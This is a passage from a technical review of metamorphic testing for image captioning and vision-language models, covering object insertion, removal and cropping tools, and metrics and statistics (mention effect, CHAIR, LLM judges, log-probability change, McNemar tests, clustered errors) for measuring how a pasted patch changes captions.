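| Azure | 88.7 | 85.7 | 96.6 |
| Oscar, base | 72.4 | 66.3 | 91.5 |
| Oscar, large | 68.6 | 62.9 | 91.7 |
| VinVL, base | 64.9 | 57.1 | 88.0 |
| VinVL, large | 63.2 | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| All six | 75.7 | 70.1 | 92.6 |

The captions contained errors in about seven out of ten pairs, by a standard that expects a caption to be complete. The true figure could be higher, since nobody checked the pairs that passed. Nearly all the errors involve the composite. Only 120 of the 16,825 confirmed pairs were reported because of an error in the original photograph's caption.

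Overlap made little difference. In MetaIC's tests, 75.0 percent of pairs broke a rule when the boxes didn't overlap, and 77.4 percent did when they overlapped most. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that hiding things caused much of the disturbance in object detectors, but it can't explain most of the failures here, because they were nearly as common without overlap.

The captions named the wrong class, omitted an object or gave the wrong number. One caption described a sheep and a zebra as "a couple of zebra", another left out a sheep standing among zebras, and a third described a single banana as "bananas". The published totals don't separate these errors, so they don't show how often the captions mentioned the inserted object. The first rule alone would have reported 17,420 of the pairs, so the number rule added only 741.

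Two examples show where errors can arise. Show, Attend and Tell correctly described a black bear in a background image. After a black horse was inserted, the model called the horse a bear at the two lowest levels of overlap, called both animals sheep at the next level, and called the bear a horse at the highest. At the two lowest levels, the regions that the model weighted most when writing "bear" covered both animals. In the other example, Oscar's detector drew accurate boxes around a woman, a frisbee and a bowl on top of the frisbee, but the caption didn't mention the bowl, so the language part of the model must have dropped it.

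Most of the false alarms came from word matching. A captioner called a bird a "parrot", which was right but missing from MetaIC's list of classes. Another caption changed from "person" to "woman", and the tool treated "a pair of scissors" as a wrong plural. Any automatic count of mentions has to handle differences in wording like these.

MetaIC compares each composite only with the original photograph and has no control patch, so we can't tell how many of the failures come from adding a cow and how many would occur after pasting in anything of the same size.

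Yu and colleagues compared MetaIC with an older tool, DeepTest, which edits the whole photograph and reports the pair if the two captions differ at all. Across the six systems, changing the brightness altered 30 percent of the captions, changing the contrast altered 52 percent, and blurring and shearing altered 57 percent each. None of these edits inserts an object, and the checkers found errors in only 12.9 to 41.2 percent of the reported pairs, depending on the system and the edit. An experimenter who counted every change of wording as an effect of the patch would therefore include many changes that a blur can also cause. MetaIC's rules ignore most rewording, but the study doesn't show how often a grey square would violate them.

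### The objection that pasted images look unnatural

In *ROME*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), three of whom had also worked on MetaIC, criticised MetaIC for making unnatural images, such as a horse standing on a roof and a spoon larger than a person. They argue that correct captions matter more for natural images, because people mainly use captioners on those, for example to help visually impaired people. They still consider unnatural test images useful.

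Their tool, also called ROME, removes objects instead. It takes the outline of an object from COCO's labels, deletes the pixels inside it, and fills the gap with LaMa, a network trained to continue the surroundings into a missing area. It never removes the largest object, because LaMa does worse on large gaps.

ROME can also remove objects from pictures it has already edited, so a few photographs yield many pairs. A photograph with n removable objects gives 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ pairs, so three objects give 19. Each object can be in both pictures, in neither, or only in the first, which makes 3ⁿ combinations, and the two pictures are identical in 2ⁿ of these. With a limit of two removals per picture, 226 photographs gave 9,250 pairs.

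ROME reverses MetaIC's rules. The second caption must not name any class that the first didn't, and it may drop only the classes of objects that ROME removed. If the removed object was the only one of its class, the second caption must not name that class. In one example, VinVL described "a group of colorful vases" in a stone window, but after ROME removed one vase, VinVL described "a group of balls".

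Yu and colleagues had 24 people rate pictures from 1 (very unnatural) to 4 (very natural). Real photographs averaged 3.56 and ROME's pictures 3.33. MetaIC's composites averaged 1.41 without overlap and 1.37 with 30 percent overlap.

ROME reported 10,242 pairs across five captioners, and the checkers confirmed 9,121, with precision between 86.5 and 92.2 percent. The confirmed errors were 41 percent wrong classes, 34 percent omissions, 23 percent wrong numbers and 2 percent wrong actions. ROME reported 22 percent of all pairs, assuming each captioner described all 9,250. Its rate was much lower than MetaIC's for the same systems, at 20.5 percent against 88.7 for Azure and 20.4 against 64.9 for the base version of VinVL.

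The difference between the MetaIC and ROME failure rates doesn't measure the effect of using more natural pictures, because the two methods also have different rules. A captioner that always repeated its first caption would fail nearly every MetaIC pair, because the inserted object has to appear in the new caption. It would pass most ROME pairs, because an unchanged caption breaks ROME's rules only if it names a removed object that was the only one of its class. ROME also leaves the largest object in place, so many of the objects it removes may never have been in the caption.

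Yu and colleagues report that the captioners Azure and "Show, Attend and Tell" often left the inserted object out of their captions for MetaIC's images, and attribute this to the images being unnatural. If this explanation is right, an experiment that inserts objects in odd places could find a weak effect for a concept that the captioner would readily name in a normal scene.

Removing an object can also cause false alarms. About a fifth of ROME's 1,121 false alarms came from badly filling the gap left by the object, which made a basket hard to recognise, for example.

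### Cropping, stretching and rotating the whole image

In *Metamorphic Testing of Image Captioning Systems via Image-Level Reduction*, Xie, Li and Chen (2023) found further flaws in both tools. MetaIC put an elephant in the sky and an oven in a pond. ROME removed oranges but left their shadows, and in one picture removed a cat's body but not its head.

The REIC method crops, stretches or rotates the whole photograph, so it adds no new content. The caption should still mention an object if at least 90 percent of its area remains, and should leave it out if no more than 20 percent remains. REIC ignores objects in between, because it isn't clear whether a good caption should mention half a chair.

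REIC therefore has to locate each captioned object, and it does so without human labels. An object detector finds most of them. When the detector can't match a word in the caption to a box, REIC hides each box in turn, once with a blur, once with a black block and once by inpainting, and captions the three results. It treats a box as the object's location only if the word disappears from all three captions. Any study that pastes or hides things could use several fills in the same way, since a caption change that appears with only one kind of fill probably comes from the fill.

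Three graduate students checked all the pairs, including those that REIC hadn't reported, so their counts give actual failure rates. On COCO photographs, between 24 and 43 percent of pairs broke the expected relation, depending on the captioner and the edit. The better captioners misclassified far fewer objects than the weaker ones, but they named cropped-out objects almost as often. One captioner still mentioned a vase after it had been cropped out, and Xie and colleagues suggest that the remaining flowers may have prompted the word. Inserting a flower might likewise lead a captioner to mention a vase.

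They also reran the two earlier tools on the same 300 COCO photographs, with up to three edited versions of each. The table shows how often each tool correctly detected a failure. Show and Tell is a captioner from 2015.

| Edit | Photographs the tool could use | Show and Tell (%) | VinVL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an object (MetaIC) | 46 | 95.9 | 47.9 |
| Remove an object (ROME) | 256 | 20.0 | 13.1 |
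| Crop | 300 | 32.4 | 22.2 |
| Stretch | 300 | 35.6 | 30.8 |
| Rotate | 300 | 33.6 | 29.2 |

Insertion produced the most failures here as well, although the rules differ between tools and the MetaIC row is based on only 121 composites. MetaIC couldn't use the other 254 photographs because it restricts where the new object can go and the size and category of the objects already there. Its results therefore come from a selected group of photographs and might differ for crowded scenes, for example. MetaIC could use 60 of 300 photographs from another collection, PASCAL, and the failure rates there were lower, at 83 percent for Show and Tell and 32 percent for VinVL.

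### Editing photographs with an image generator

Generative inpainting can swap one object for another in the same place. Rösch, Oswald and colleagues (2024) used it in *Enhancing Conceptual Understanding in Multimodal Contrastive Learning through Hard Negative Samples* to make InpaintCOCO, a set of 1,260 picture pairs. An annotator typed the name of an object in a COCO photograph, such as "fire hydrant", and a segmentation model marked its pixels. The annotator then typed a replacement, such as "yellow fire hydrant", and chose among three pictures generated by Stable Diffusion. If none was good enough, the annotator tried again or skipped the photograph. Finally, the annotator wrote a new caption. The object changes in 452 pairs, the colour in 465 and the size in 343. New objects always come from the same broad category as the old ones, so a cat might become another animal but not a chair.

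The study tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, and didn't collect written captions. For each pair of original and edited pictures, CLIP was right only if it scored each picture's caption higher with that picture than with the other. The standard CLIP model got 78 percent of the object pairs right, 62 percent of the colour pairs and 26 percent of the size pairs. Guessing would give about 25 percent, so CLIP seems to have hardly detected the size changes. In a captioning study, a swapped object would probably show up in the text more reliably than a change of size.

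Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, tested newer models, but asked them questions instead of collecting free captions. They removed an expected part from each of 118 photographs, such as an aeroplane's horizontal stabiliser. An image editing model made most of the edits, and people rejected the ones that failed or looked unnatural. Ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then had to classify the part as clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

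On the original photographs, the models judged the part visible 93 to 98 percent of the time. On the edited ones, they correctly answered "not visible" only 44.1 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 75.4 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the time. The ranking depends a good deal on the middle answer, "hard to see", which Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose in 39.8 percent of cases. It called the missing part "clearly visible" in only 16.1 percent, less than any other model, while Qwen 3.5 Flash did so in 51.7 percent.

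Giving the models help had a limited effect. Guo and colleagues gave them a made-up report from an object detector that had found no such part. With the report, Qwen 3.5 Plus rose from 48.3 to 73.7 percent, but most models gained much less. Letting three of the models crop the picture and adjust its brightness and contrast barely helped. One model cropped the picture to where the stabiliser should have been, found nothing there, and concluded that the crop had cut the stabiliser off. More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.2 either. The study's 118 photographs are enough to show that the problem exists but not to rank the models precisely, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge.

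If a model can report an engine that isn't there because aeroplanes have engines, then a caption that names an inserted object doesn't prove that the model detected it. The same bias towards expected scenes might also explain why MetaIC's captioners sometimes left out a large animal in an unlikely place, though these were different models doing a different task, and short captions leave things out anyway.

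### Naturalness against knowing exactly what changed

Pasting a patch leaves every pixel outside it unchanged, which none of the other edits fully achieves. Inpainting has to generate the pixels behind a removed object, and if the generator also alters other pixels, the experimenter has to copy the originals back. Cropping keeps the picture natural but changes the relative size and position of everything that remains, so a change in the caption could have several causes.

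The naturalness objection is strongest when the goal is to find errors that users will run into, as it is for ROME. An experiment on concepts instead deliberately pairs things that rarely appear together, such as a dog and a kitchen, so its images are somewhat unlikely by design.

The composites that raters disliked were stranger than they needed to be. A horse on a roof and a giant spoon result from choosing the object, place and size at random, not from pasting itself. An experimenter could paste the dog onto the kitchen floor at a plausible size and leave the other pixels alone. The hard edges and mismatched lighting would remain, but a control patch can have those too. The ratings don't show how natural careful composites would look, since MetaIC didn't include any.

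A captioner also scored better on ordinary photographs after further training on unnatural ones. Yu and colleagues corrected the captions of some MetaIC composites and trained Oscar further on them. Its CIDEr score on COCO, which measures agreement with human-written captions, rose from 137.6 to 141.1. When the ROME study did the same with ROME's more natural pictures, the score rose to 140.8. Extra training on ordinary photographs might have produced some of the gain in both cases. Still, if the errors on pasted images occurred only because the pictures looked strange, it would be surprising for those corrections to help as much as corrections to natural-looking images.

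Using a ROME pair in reverse gives both a natural picture and an exactly known change. Pasting a dog's original pixels back into a photograph from which ROME removed it restores the real photograph, with its real shadows and lighting, and the two pictures differ only where the dog was. The unnatural picture is now the one without the dog, where the filled gap may still show a shadow. But this works only for a dog in a place where someone has already photographed one. To test how a dog changes the caption of a kitchen that never had one, the experimenter still has to paste in a dog from another picture.

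## Measuring how a caption changes

Suppose an experimenter pastes a picture of a dog into each of 200 photographs, and a model captions each photograph once without the patch and once with it. The model mentions a dog in 2 captions without the patch and in 130 with it. The number of captions that name the photograph's original main object, such as a bus or a bowl of fruit, falls from 190 to 150. These numbers and all later details of the example are invented.

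### Mention effect and displacement

The mention effect is the mention rate of the patch's concept with the patch minus the rate without it:

mention effect = 130/200 − 2/200 = 0.65 − 0.01 = 0.64

Displacement works the same way in the other direction. It is the mention rate of the main object without the patch minus the rate with it:

displacement = 190/200 − 150/200 = 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20

The patch raises mentions of a dog by 64 percentage points and lowers mentions of the main object by 20 points. An experimenter who read only the captions with the patch would find the main object missing from 50 and might blame the patch for all 50, but the model had already left it out of 10 without the patch. The two measures also separate failures that MetaIC's noun rules group together.

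The mention effect can't exceed one minus the original mention rate. If the captions already mention a dog in 60 percent of the photographs, the patch can add at most 40 points. The measure therefore understates the effect of concepts that are common in the background images. The easiest remedy is to use photographs that don't contain the concept.

Displacement has a subtler problem. If the experimenter picks the main object from the caption of the untouched photograph, the mention rate without the patch is 100 percent by construction. A second caption of the same photograph would sometimes name something else, so the rate would fall even without a patch. The experimenter can avoid this by taking the main object from the dataset's labels, or from a separate caption that isn't used to compute the mention rate.

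Counting one main object also ignores everything else in the scene. A broader version defines displacement as the fall in object recall, which is the share of all labelled objects that the captions name. This version depends heavily on caption length, because one short sentence has room for only two or three objects. The model should therefore get the same instruction and length limit for both captions.

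### Which words count as a mention

Searching the captions for "dog" misses "a puppy on the floor" and wrongly counts "a man eating a hot dog". Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, dealt with both problems for COCO's 80 object classes. Their program splits a caption into words, makes plurals singular, and uses a list of synonyms to map words to classes, so that "player" counts as "person". It also checks for two-word names, so it doesn't count "hot dog" as a dog. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) gives "puppy", "chihuahua" and "poodle" as words that map to "dog".

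Rohrbach and colleagues wanted to measure hallucination, which here means naming objects that aren't in the image. Their measure, CHAIR, has two forms:

CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

An object counts as present if COCO's labels or any of the human-written captions include it. Both sources are needed because COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and people often leave out objects that the labels include. By this measure, between 7.4 and 17.7 percent of captions from the captioning models of the time contained a hallucinated object.

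In an insertion experiment, CHAIR would count a correct mention of the pasted dog as a hallucination, since the dog appears in neither the image's object annotations nor its reference captions. The experimenter has to add the dog to the list of objects present. A rise in CHAIR after insertion then means that the patch made the model name other things that aren't there. Rohrbach and colleagues saw this kind of chain, where wrongly naming a dog led the model to name a frisbee, and wrongly naming a cat led it to name a chair.

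CHAIR's word matching suits short captions better than the long descriptions that newer models write. *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that it counts "toilet seat" as a chair, because "seat" is on the list of synonyms. When a caption said that a fruit display would appeal to customers, it counted "customers" as people in the picture. A captioner can also score well by saying little. If it names one object correctly in the whole dataset and otherwise writes "a natural scene", its score is perfect. *OVFact* (2025) makes the same criticism and adds that CHAIR works only for COCO's classes. Researchers still use CHAIR, but *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026), for example, also reports object recall, which penalises a captioner that names nothing.

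An experiment with one concept needs only a short list of words, which a person can check by reading the captions. In the dog example, they would read the 130 captions the program counted, to find false matches like "a dog bed", and the 70 it didn't, to find breeds missing from the list. Checking fifty concepts takes much longer, and a language model can do some of the work.

### Language models as judges

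A judge is a language model that reads a caption and answers a question about it, such as "does this text say that there is a dog in the image?" Kaul and colleagues asked three versions of the open model FLAN-T5 about each description, wording the question three ways. The answers sometimes differed between versions and between wordings, so the researchers kept a verdict only if all nine answers agreed. According to human checks, 96 percent of the hallucinations that this method reported were real, compared with 91 percent for CHAIR.

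Newer judges also agree well with people on yes-or-no questions. In *VRIQ* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged whether 1,045 image descriptions by five models correctly identified what the images showed. It agreed with human labels on 92.8 percent of them, and on 89.0 to 97.1 percent for individual models. A second judge from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with GPT-5.2 on 97.4 percent. The study also reports Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

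κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater answered at random, keeping their usual rates of "yes" and "no". The result was 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

κ can mislead when almost every answer is the same, as with captions of photographs that have no dog. Suppose each of two judges finds a dog in 2 of the 200 captions without the patch, and they agree on only one of these. They agree on 198 captions, or 99 percent. But chance alone would give 98.02 percent, so κ is only 0.49. It makes more sense to calculate κ on the captions with and without the patch together.

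Judges are less reliable when they have to give a graded score. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) compared an automated judge with people on 120 descriptions of scientific figures. Their scores had a correlation of 0.68, and the judge scored the descriptions 15 points lower on average than people did. The gap was 9.4 points for descriptions by Gemma 3 27B and 25.6 for those by GPT-5.2, so the judge would distort a comparison between the two models. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) found better agreement with people (a correlation of 0.82 on 250 responses) and traced most of the disagreements it examined to excessive leniency or superficial keyword matching. A judge that matches keywords would make the same mistake with "dog bed" that a word list makes.

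In the *CapProbe* test, a judge answers multiple-choice questions about a picture using only its caption. *CapProbe* (2026) reports that three judges ranked three captioning models in the same order but gave them very different scores, mainly because some judges guessed more often when the caption didn't contain the answer. An experimenter should therefore use the same judge for every caption.

Even then, the judge's errors usually make the mention effect look smaller. Let s be the share of real mentions that the judge finds, and f the share of other captions in which it wrongly finds one. If the true mention rate is r, the judge reports

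s r + f (1 − r)

If the judge detects a real mention of the concept with probability s and reports a false one with probability f, the reported mention rate with the patch minus the rate without it equals (s − f) times the true effect. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, a true effect of 64 points is measured as about 58. This assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both sets of captions, which may not hold, since pasting a dog into an image can lead to odd captions that are harder to judge.

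### Part of the scene, a pasted picture, or the wrong name

A caption can mention the patch in different ways, and a mention rate combines some of them and misses others. In the example, the 200 captions with the patch might divide like this:

| How the caption treats the patch | Invented caption | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| As part of the scene | "a dog standing in a kitchen" | 104 |
| As a picture | "a kitchen with a photo of a dog stuck on it" | 26 |
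| With a wrong name | "a cat on a kitchen floor" | 18 |
| Not at all | "a kitchen with a wooden table" | 52 |

The first two rows make up the 130 captions that mention a dog. Captions in the first row describe the dog as part of the scene, so they are evidence of how the model might describe a real dog in that place. Captions in the second row describe the dog as a pasted picture. This is correct, but it doesn't show how a dog changes the caption of a kitchen, because a picture of a dog doesn't stand, eat or belong to anyone in the scene. If two concepts have the same mention effect, but the captions describe one mostly as part of the scene and the other mostly as a pasted picture, calling them equally strong would be misleading.

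If the captioner misnames the inserted object, the caption adds nothing to the mention effect, even though the patch has changed it. Captioning the patch alone at its final size shows whether the exemplar or the background caused the mistake. A wrong name can also change the rest of the sentence. Rohrbach and colleagues compared a captioner with a version of itself that couldn't name absent objects, and found that the words after a hallucinated object differed 47.3 percent of the time. In one case the captioner wrongly wrote "a cat laying on the ground with a frisbee". The restricted version wrote "a black and white animal laying on the ground", which corrected the animal but left out the frisbee that was in the image.

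"Animal" in that caption is vague but correct, and experimenters have to decide beforehand whether to count such words. They could use a graded score like the one in *ALOHa* (2024), which uses a language model to extract the objects from a caption and then compares their names by embedding similarity, so calling a dog a "wolf" counts as a smaller error than calling it a "potato". But this score wouldn't distinguish a caption that mentions a dog from one that mentions a photo of a dog. A judge that chooses among the four rows of the table could make that distinction if it is also told what the patch shows and where it is. Otherwise it can't tell whether "cat" refers to the patch or to a cat that was already in the photograph.

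### The instruction changes what the model mentions

A model may leave a patch out of its caption because the instruction asked for something else. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested this by adapting a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit.

Shin made 48 images by adding either a yellow star or a faint disc to the left or right lung in 12 medical images of the chest. The object was 4 percent as wide as the image, so it covered less than 0.2 percent of a square image. Four models saw each image under two instructions, one to count the pairs of ribs carefully and the other to describe everything they saw, "including anything unexpected or artificial". Two language models judged whether each response reported the object, and they agreed closely (κ = 0.918 on 375 responses).

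The first two columns of numbers show how often each model failed to report the star. The last column shows how often it reported an artificial object in images where Shin had added nothing.

| Model | Star omitted when counting ribs (%) | Star omitted in open description (%) | Object reported when none was added, open description (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 4 | 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 21 | 9 |
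| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46 | 12 | 18 |

GPT-4o mentioned the star in nearly every open description but never when counting ribs in the same images. The counting task alone might suggest that the model can't detect a small star. The results for the disc were similar. Both GPT models always omitted it when counting, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported it 70 percent of the time.

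The open instruction also encouraged false reports. For images captioned both with and without the patch, GPT-4o reported the added object 86 percent of the time, the second-highest rate of the four models. It also reported an artificial object in 36 percent of the images without one. Subtracting this rate, as in the mention effect, leaves a difference of 50 points, the lowest of the four, while the two Claude models reach 73. The captions without the patch need the same instruction as those with it so that the subtraction accounts for these false reports.

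Not every response counted as a "report" in this study named the star. Some said only that there was an artificial object on the scan, which the instruction had come close to suggesting. The 12 images contained two duplicates, and two of the distinct images weren't X-rays, but excluding those two and merging the duplicates didn't reverse any of the differences. No independent human raters checked the judges. One of the judges, Claude Haiku 4.5, was also among the models tested, but rescoring its responses with only the other judge changed no rate by more than 5 points.

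None of the four models is a current flagship. Shin tested three larger models, but only on written descriptions of scans. The models were told to report on a lung nodule, and the text also mentioned a dangerous second finding. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the second finding almost every time, while Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83 to 96 percent of cases. The effect of the instruction seems to vary a lot between model families, and newer models don't necessarily avoid it.

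A model's answer to a direct question, such as whether the image contains a dog, may not match its caption, so the question can't replace the caption. In one example from Kaul and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model from 2023, didn't mention a traffic light when describing a picture that had none, but answered yes when asked if there was one. They also ranked 11 models by how well they avoided reporting absent objects, once using free descriptions and once using yes-or-no answers, and the two rankings barely agreed (a rank correlation of 0.2). They gave every image the same neutral instruction, "Describe this image in detail", which is a sensible default for patch insertion. A direct question is still useful as a second measure, to check whether the model can report a patch that its caption leaves out.

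### Distance between sentence embeddings

Word counts find only the changes that someone thought to count. A measure of the whole sentence can find others, such as "standing" becoming "walking". The usual method is the cosine similarity between the captions' embeddings, which a text encoder E computes. *VIXEN* (2024) uses this similarity to compare written descriptions of image edits, with an encoder that produces 768 numbers per sentence. Subtracting it from one gives a distance:

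distance = 1 − cos(E(Y), E(Y′))

where Y is the caption without the patch and Y′ the caption with it.

The distance between two captions often depends more on their wording than on their meaning. Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), in *VISLA Benchmark*, collected sets of three captions. The first two have the same meaning in different words, and the third has nearly the same words as the first but a different meaning. In one set, the first caption says that a white horse is pulling a trolley behind it, the second says that a white horse in front of the trolley is pulling it, and the third says that the horse is pulling a trolley in front of it. None of the 54 models they tested placed the first two closest together.

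Other studies show how small the distances can be. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) changed a colour or a relation in several thousand captions and compared the results with the originals using CLIP's text encoder. The average similarity was 0.943 after a colour change and 0.992 after a relation change. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a long sentence about research grants that "may" be available. Changing "may" to "may very well" gave a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences gave 0.98, so reversing the meaning lowered the similarity less than adding two words did.

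This could also hide the difference between a dog in the scene and a picture of a dog. In a small exploratory test, *Perceptual Reality Transformer* (2025) examined sentences like "I saw a pattern" and "I imagined a pattern", which share their content but make different claims. Cosine similarity was often higher for the sentence with the same words than for the one with the same meaning. According to the study, the vectors may still contain the distinction, even if cosine similarity gives it little weight.

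Words also differ in how much they change a caption's embedding. *RoCOCO* (2023) scored words by how much deleting each one changes the embedding, and the least influential words were much the same across models. If "dog" changes the embedding much more than "fork" does, dogs will seem to change captions more than forks, even if the captioner names both equally often. Embedding distance is therefore a poor way to compare concepts. It works better as a filter, for example for sorting the 200 pairs and reading those with the largest distances to see what the word lists missed.

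### How much less likely the original caption becomes

The measures so far need the model to write a new caption. Another approach keeps the old one, Y₀, and calculates how likely the model would be to write it after someone inserts the patch:

Δ = log p(Y₀ | x) − log p(Y₀ | x ⊕ a)

The experimenter feeds Y₀ to the model one word at a time, instead of letting it generate a caption, and records the probability it gives to each next word. Because the caption's probability is the product of these probabilities, Δ is the sum of the differences in log-probability for the individual words. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the same sum to measure how much a model's text depends on a region of the image, but it blocks the region's image tokens instead of changing pixels. *DocAttriBench* (2026) hides regions of scanned documents and divides its version of Δ by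 the number of tokens so that long and short answers can be compared.

Δ can detect a change too small to alter the caption. If the probability of "kitchen" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the model will probably still write "kitchen", and a mention rate based on one caption would miss the change. But computing Δ requires the model's word probabilities, which companies don't always provide.

Suppose the original caption is "a kitchen with a wooden table and four chairs". With the dog in place, the probability of "kitchen" after "a" falls from 0.5 to 0.05, because the model now prefers "dog". The probability of "four" falls from 0.4 to 0.3, and the other seven words don't change. Then

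Δ = log(0.5/0.05) + log(0.4/0.3) = 2.30 + 0.29 = 2.59

with natural logarithms, so the original caption is now about 13 times less likely. Almost all of the fall comes from one word. Dividing by nine words gives 0.29 per word, which looks like a mild effect on the whole sentence and hides the large one on "kitchen".

Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, saw the same pattern when they replaced whole images with blurred versions. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 had answered that Leonardo da Vinci created a painting. Blurring the image hardly changed the probabilities of words like "painting" and "by", or of the later pieces of the name, which are easy to guess from the first. They therefore kept only the tokens whose log-probability fell by more than a threshold. They also left out the first token, which depends strongly on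 the image but mostly determines how the sentence begins. In a captioning experiment, the simplest approach is to report Δ for each noun separately.

Later words can also seem independent of the picture because the caption already contains the information. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) replaced a model's internal record of an image, mid-answer, with that of an edited image whose colours had been changed so that the correct count was different. The swap had less effect after the model had written down the attributes it needed. Similarly, once the experimenter has forced a caption to include "a kitchen", the words "wooden table" could be likely to follow, regardless of how the dog would have affected them in a caption the model wrote itself.

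The patch may have an influence even if Δ is small. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) warns that a word's probability can first rise and then fall as more of the image becomes visible, so comparing two points may miss a change in between. Δ also shows only that the old caption has become less likely, not what the model would write instead. To find out whether the model would name the dog, the experimenter can calculate the probability of "dog" where the original caption has "kitchen".

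### Sampling noise

Because the model samples its words, two captions of the same unpatched photograph will often differ. In the example, captions name the main object 95 percent of the time without the patch. If every photograph had the same chance, exactly one of two captions of an unpatched photograph would name the main object with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, or in 19 of the 200 photographs on average.

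About half of these would lose the object and half would gain it. Mention effect and displacement are differences between two rates, so the losses and gains cancel on average, and noise makes the estimates less precise without pushing them up or down. Embedding distance can't be negative, so noise always adds to it, and a patch with no effect would still produce a positive average. The remedy is to caption each untouched photograph twice and subtract:

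excess distance = average distance(without patch, with patch) − average distance(without patch, without patch again)

The same applies to any count of captions that "changed". If the patch makes the captions more varied, some of the excess will come from that variety. Captioning the composites twice as well, and subtracting the average of the two baselines, helps correct for this.

Most models have a temperature setting, and at zero they pick the most probable word every time. This removes most of the noise, but a tiny change in probability can then switch the whole caption while a larger one has no visible effect. Some models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, don't offer this setting. Results can also change over time, even at temperature zero. When Shin repeated the written nodule task after three weeks, the two GPT-4o models reported the second finding in 19 to 20 percent of cases, up from 8 to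 9 percent. The judges read full responses the second time instead of the first 1,500 characters, which may explain some of the rise, but the models may also have changed. It is safest to collect the captions with and without the patch in the same session, in random order.

### A paired test

Each photograph has a caption with the patch and one without it, so the data come in pairs. For the main object, the 200 pairs might look like this:

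| | Named with the patch | Not named with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Named without the patch | 145 | 45 |
| Not named without the patch | 5 | 5 |

McNemar's test uses only the 50 photographs in which the two captions disagree, because the 150 in which they agree give no information about the direction of the effect. If the patch had no effect, each of the 50 would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. Under that assumption, the exact test gives a probability of about 4 in a billion for a split at least as uneven as 45 to 5. Shin used the same test. GPT-4o reported the star only in the open description in 21 pairs and only when counting in none, which gives p = 2 × (1/2)²¹, or about one in a million.

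A p-value doesn't say how large the effect is or how precisely the experiment measured it. With b losses, c gains and N photographs, the standard error of the displacement is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N = √(50 − 8) / 200 = 0.032

so the 95 percent interval runs from about 14 to 26 points. The same formula gives the mention effect an interval of 57 to 71 points, if both of the captions that mentioned a dog at first still do so with the patch.

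### Trials that share a photograph or an exemplar

These intervals assume that the 200 photographs are independent trials, which they aren't if the experimenter used only a few dogs. Suppose the experimenter inserted each of ten dog pictures into 20 of the photographs, and their mention effects were 90, 85, 85, 80, 75, 70, 60, 45, 30 and 20 points. The average is still 64, but the effect depends on the dog, so twenty photographs with the same dog provide less information than twenty with different dogs.

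The simplest correction treats each dog as one observation. The standard deviation of the ten effects is 24.6 points, so the standard error of their average is 24.6/√10 = 7.8 points, compared with 3.4 from the earlier formula. With the wider margins appropriate for ten observations, the interval for the mention effect is about 46 to 82 points. Most of the variation comes from the dogs, so adding more photographs would narrow the interval only a little, while adding more dogs would narrow it much more.

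The same problem arises when a benchmark has several questions about one passage of text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust for how similar the results within a group are. Each group counts as one observation if its results are identical, and the usual formula is right if they are unrelated. *evalci* (2026) describes software that instead resamples whole groups at random with replacement, recalculates the result each time, and uses the spread of the results as the interval. The software also treats repeated captions of one photograph as a group, so ten captions for each of 200 photographs don't count as 2,000 independent trials.

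Correcting for reused items can widen an interval substantially in real data. Shin's written scenarios combined eight nodule descriptions with eight dangerous findings. When GPT-4o had to focus on the nodule, it reported the dangerous finding in 8 percent of the scenarios. The interval was 2 to 14 percent when the scenarios were treated as independent, and 0 to 23 percent when the descriptions and findings were resampled.

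A fuller experiment would paste every dog into every photograph. Each trial would then share its dog with some trials and its photograph with others, so clustering the standard errors by only one of these would ignore the correlation from the other. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) clustered by both person and question in a study of language models where up to 2,700 invented people answered each of 116 survey questions. A patch experiment can likewise cluster by both dog and photograph. This doesn't change the mention effect, but the interval around it then accounts for the choice of dogs and the choice of photographs.

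## Controlling patch size and position

An experimenter who pastes every dog into every photograph must still choose each dog's size and position. Both can affect whether a caption mentions the dog. The model's preprocessing can then change them, because it may shrink, crop or divide the picture before the vision encoder receives it.

### Three ways to state a size

"A tenth of the image" can mean a tenth of its width or a tenth of its area. LLaVA-1.5 divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into 14-pixel squares, giving 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens. A patch a tenth as wide as this image is about 34 pixels across, while a patch covering a tenth of its area is √0.1 × 336 ≈ 106 pixels across.

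| | One tenth of the width | One tenth of the area |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the patch (pixels) | 34 | 106 |
| Share of the image area (%) | 1 | 10 |
| Area, counted in squares | 5.9 | 57 |
| Image tokens the patch touches | 9 to 16 | 64 to 81 |

The last row is a range because the edges of a patch rarely line up with the grid. If a patch is w pixels wide, the squares are P pixels wide, and the patch starts o pixels to the right of a grid line, it touches

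⌈(o + w) / P⌉

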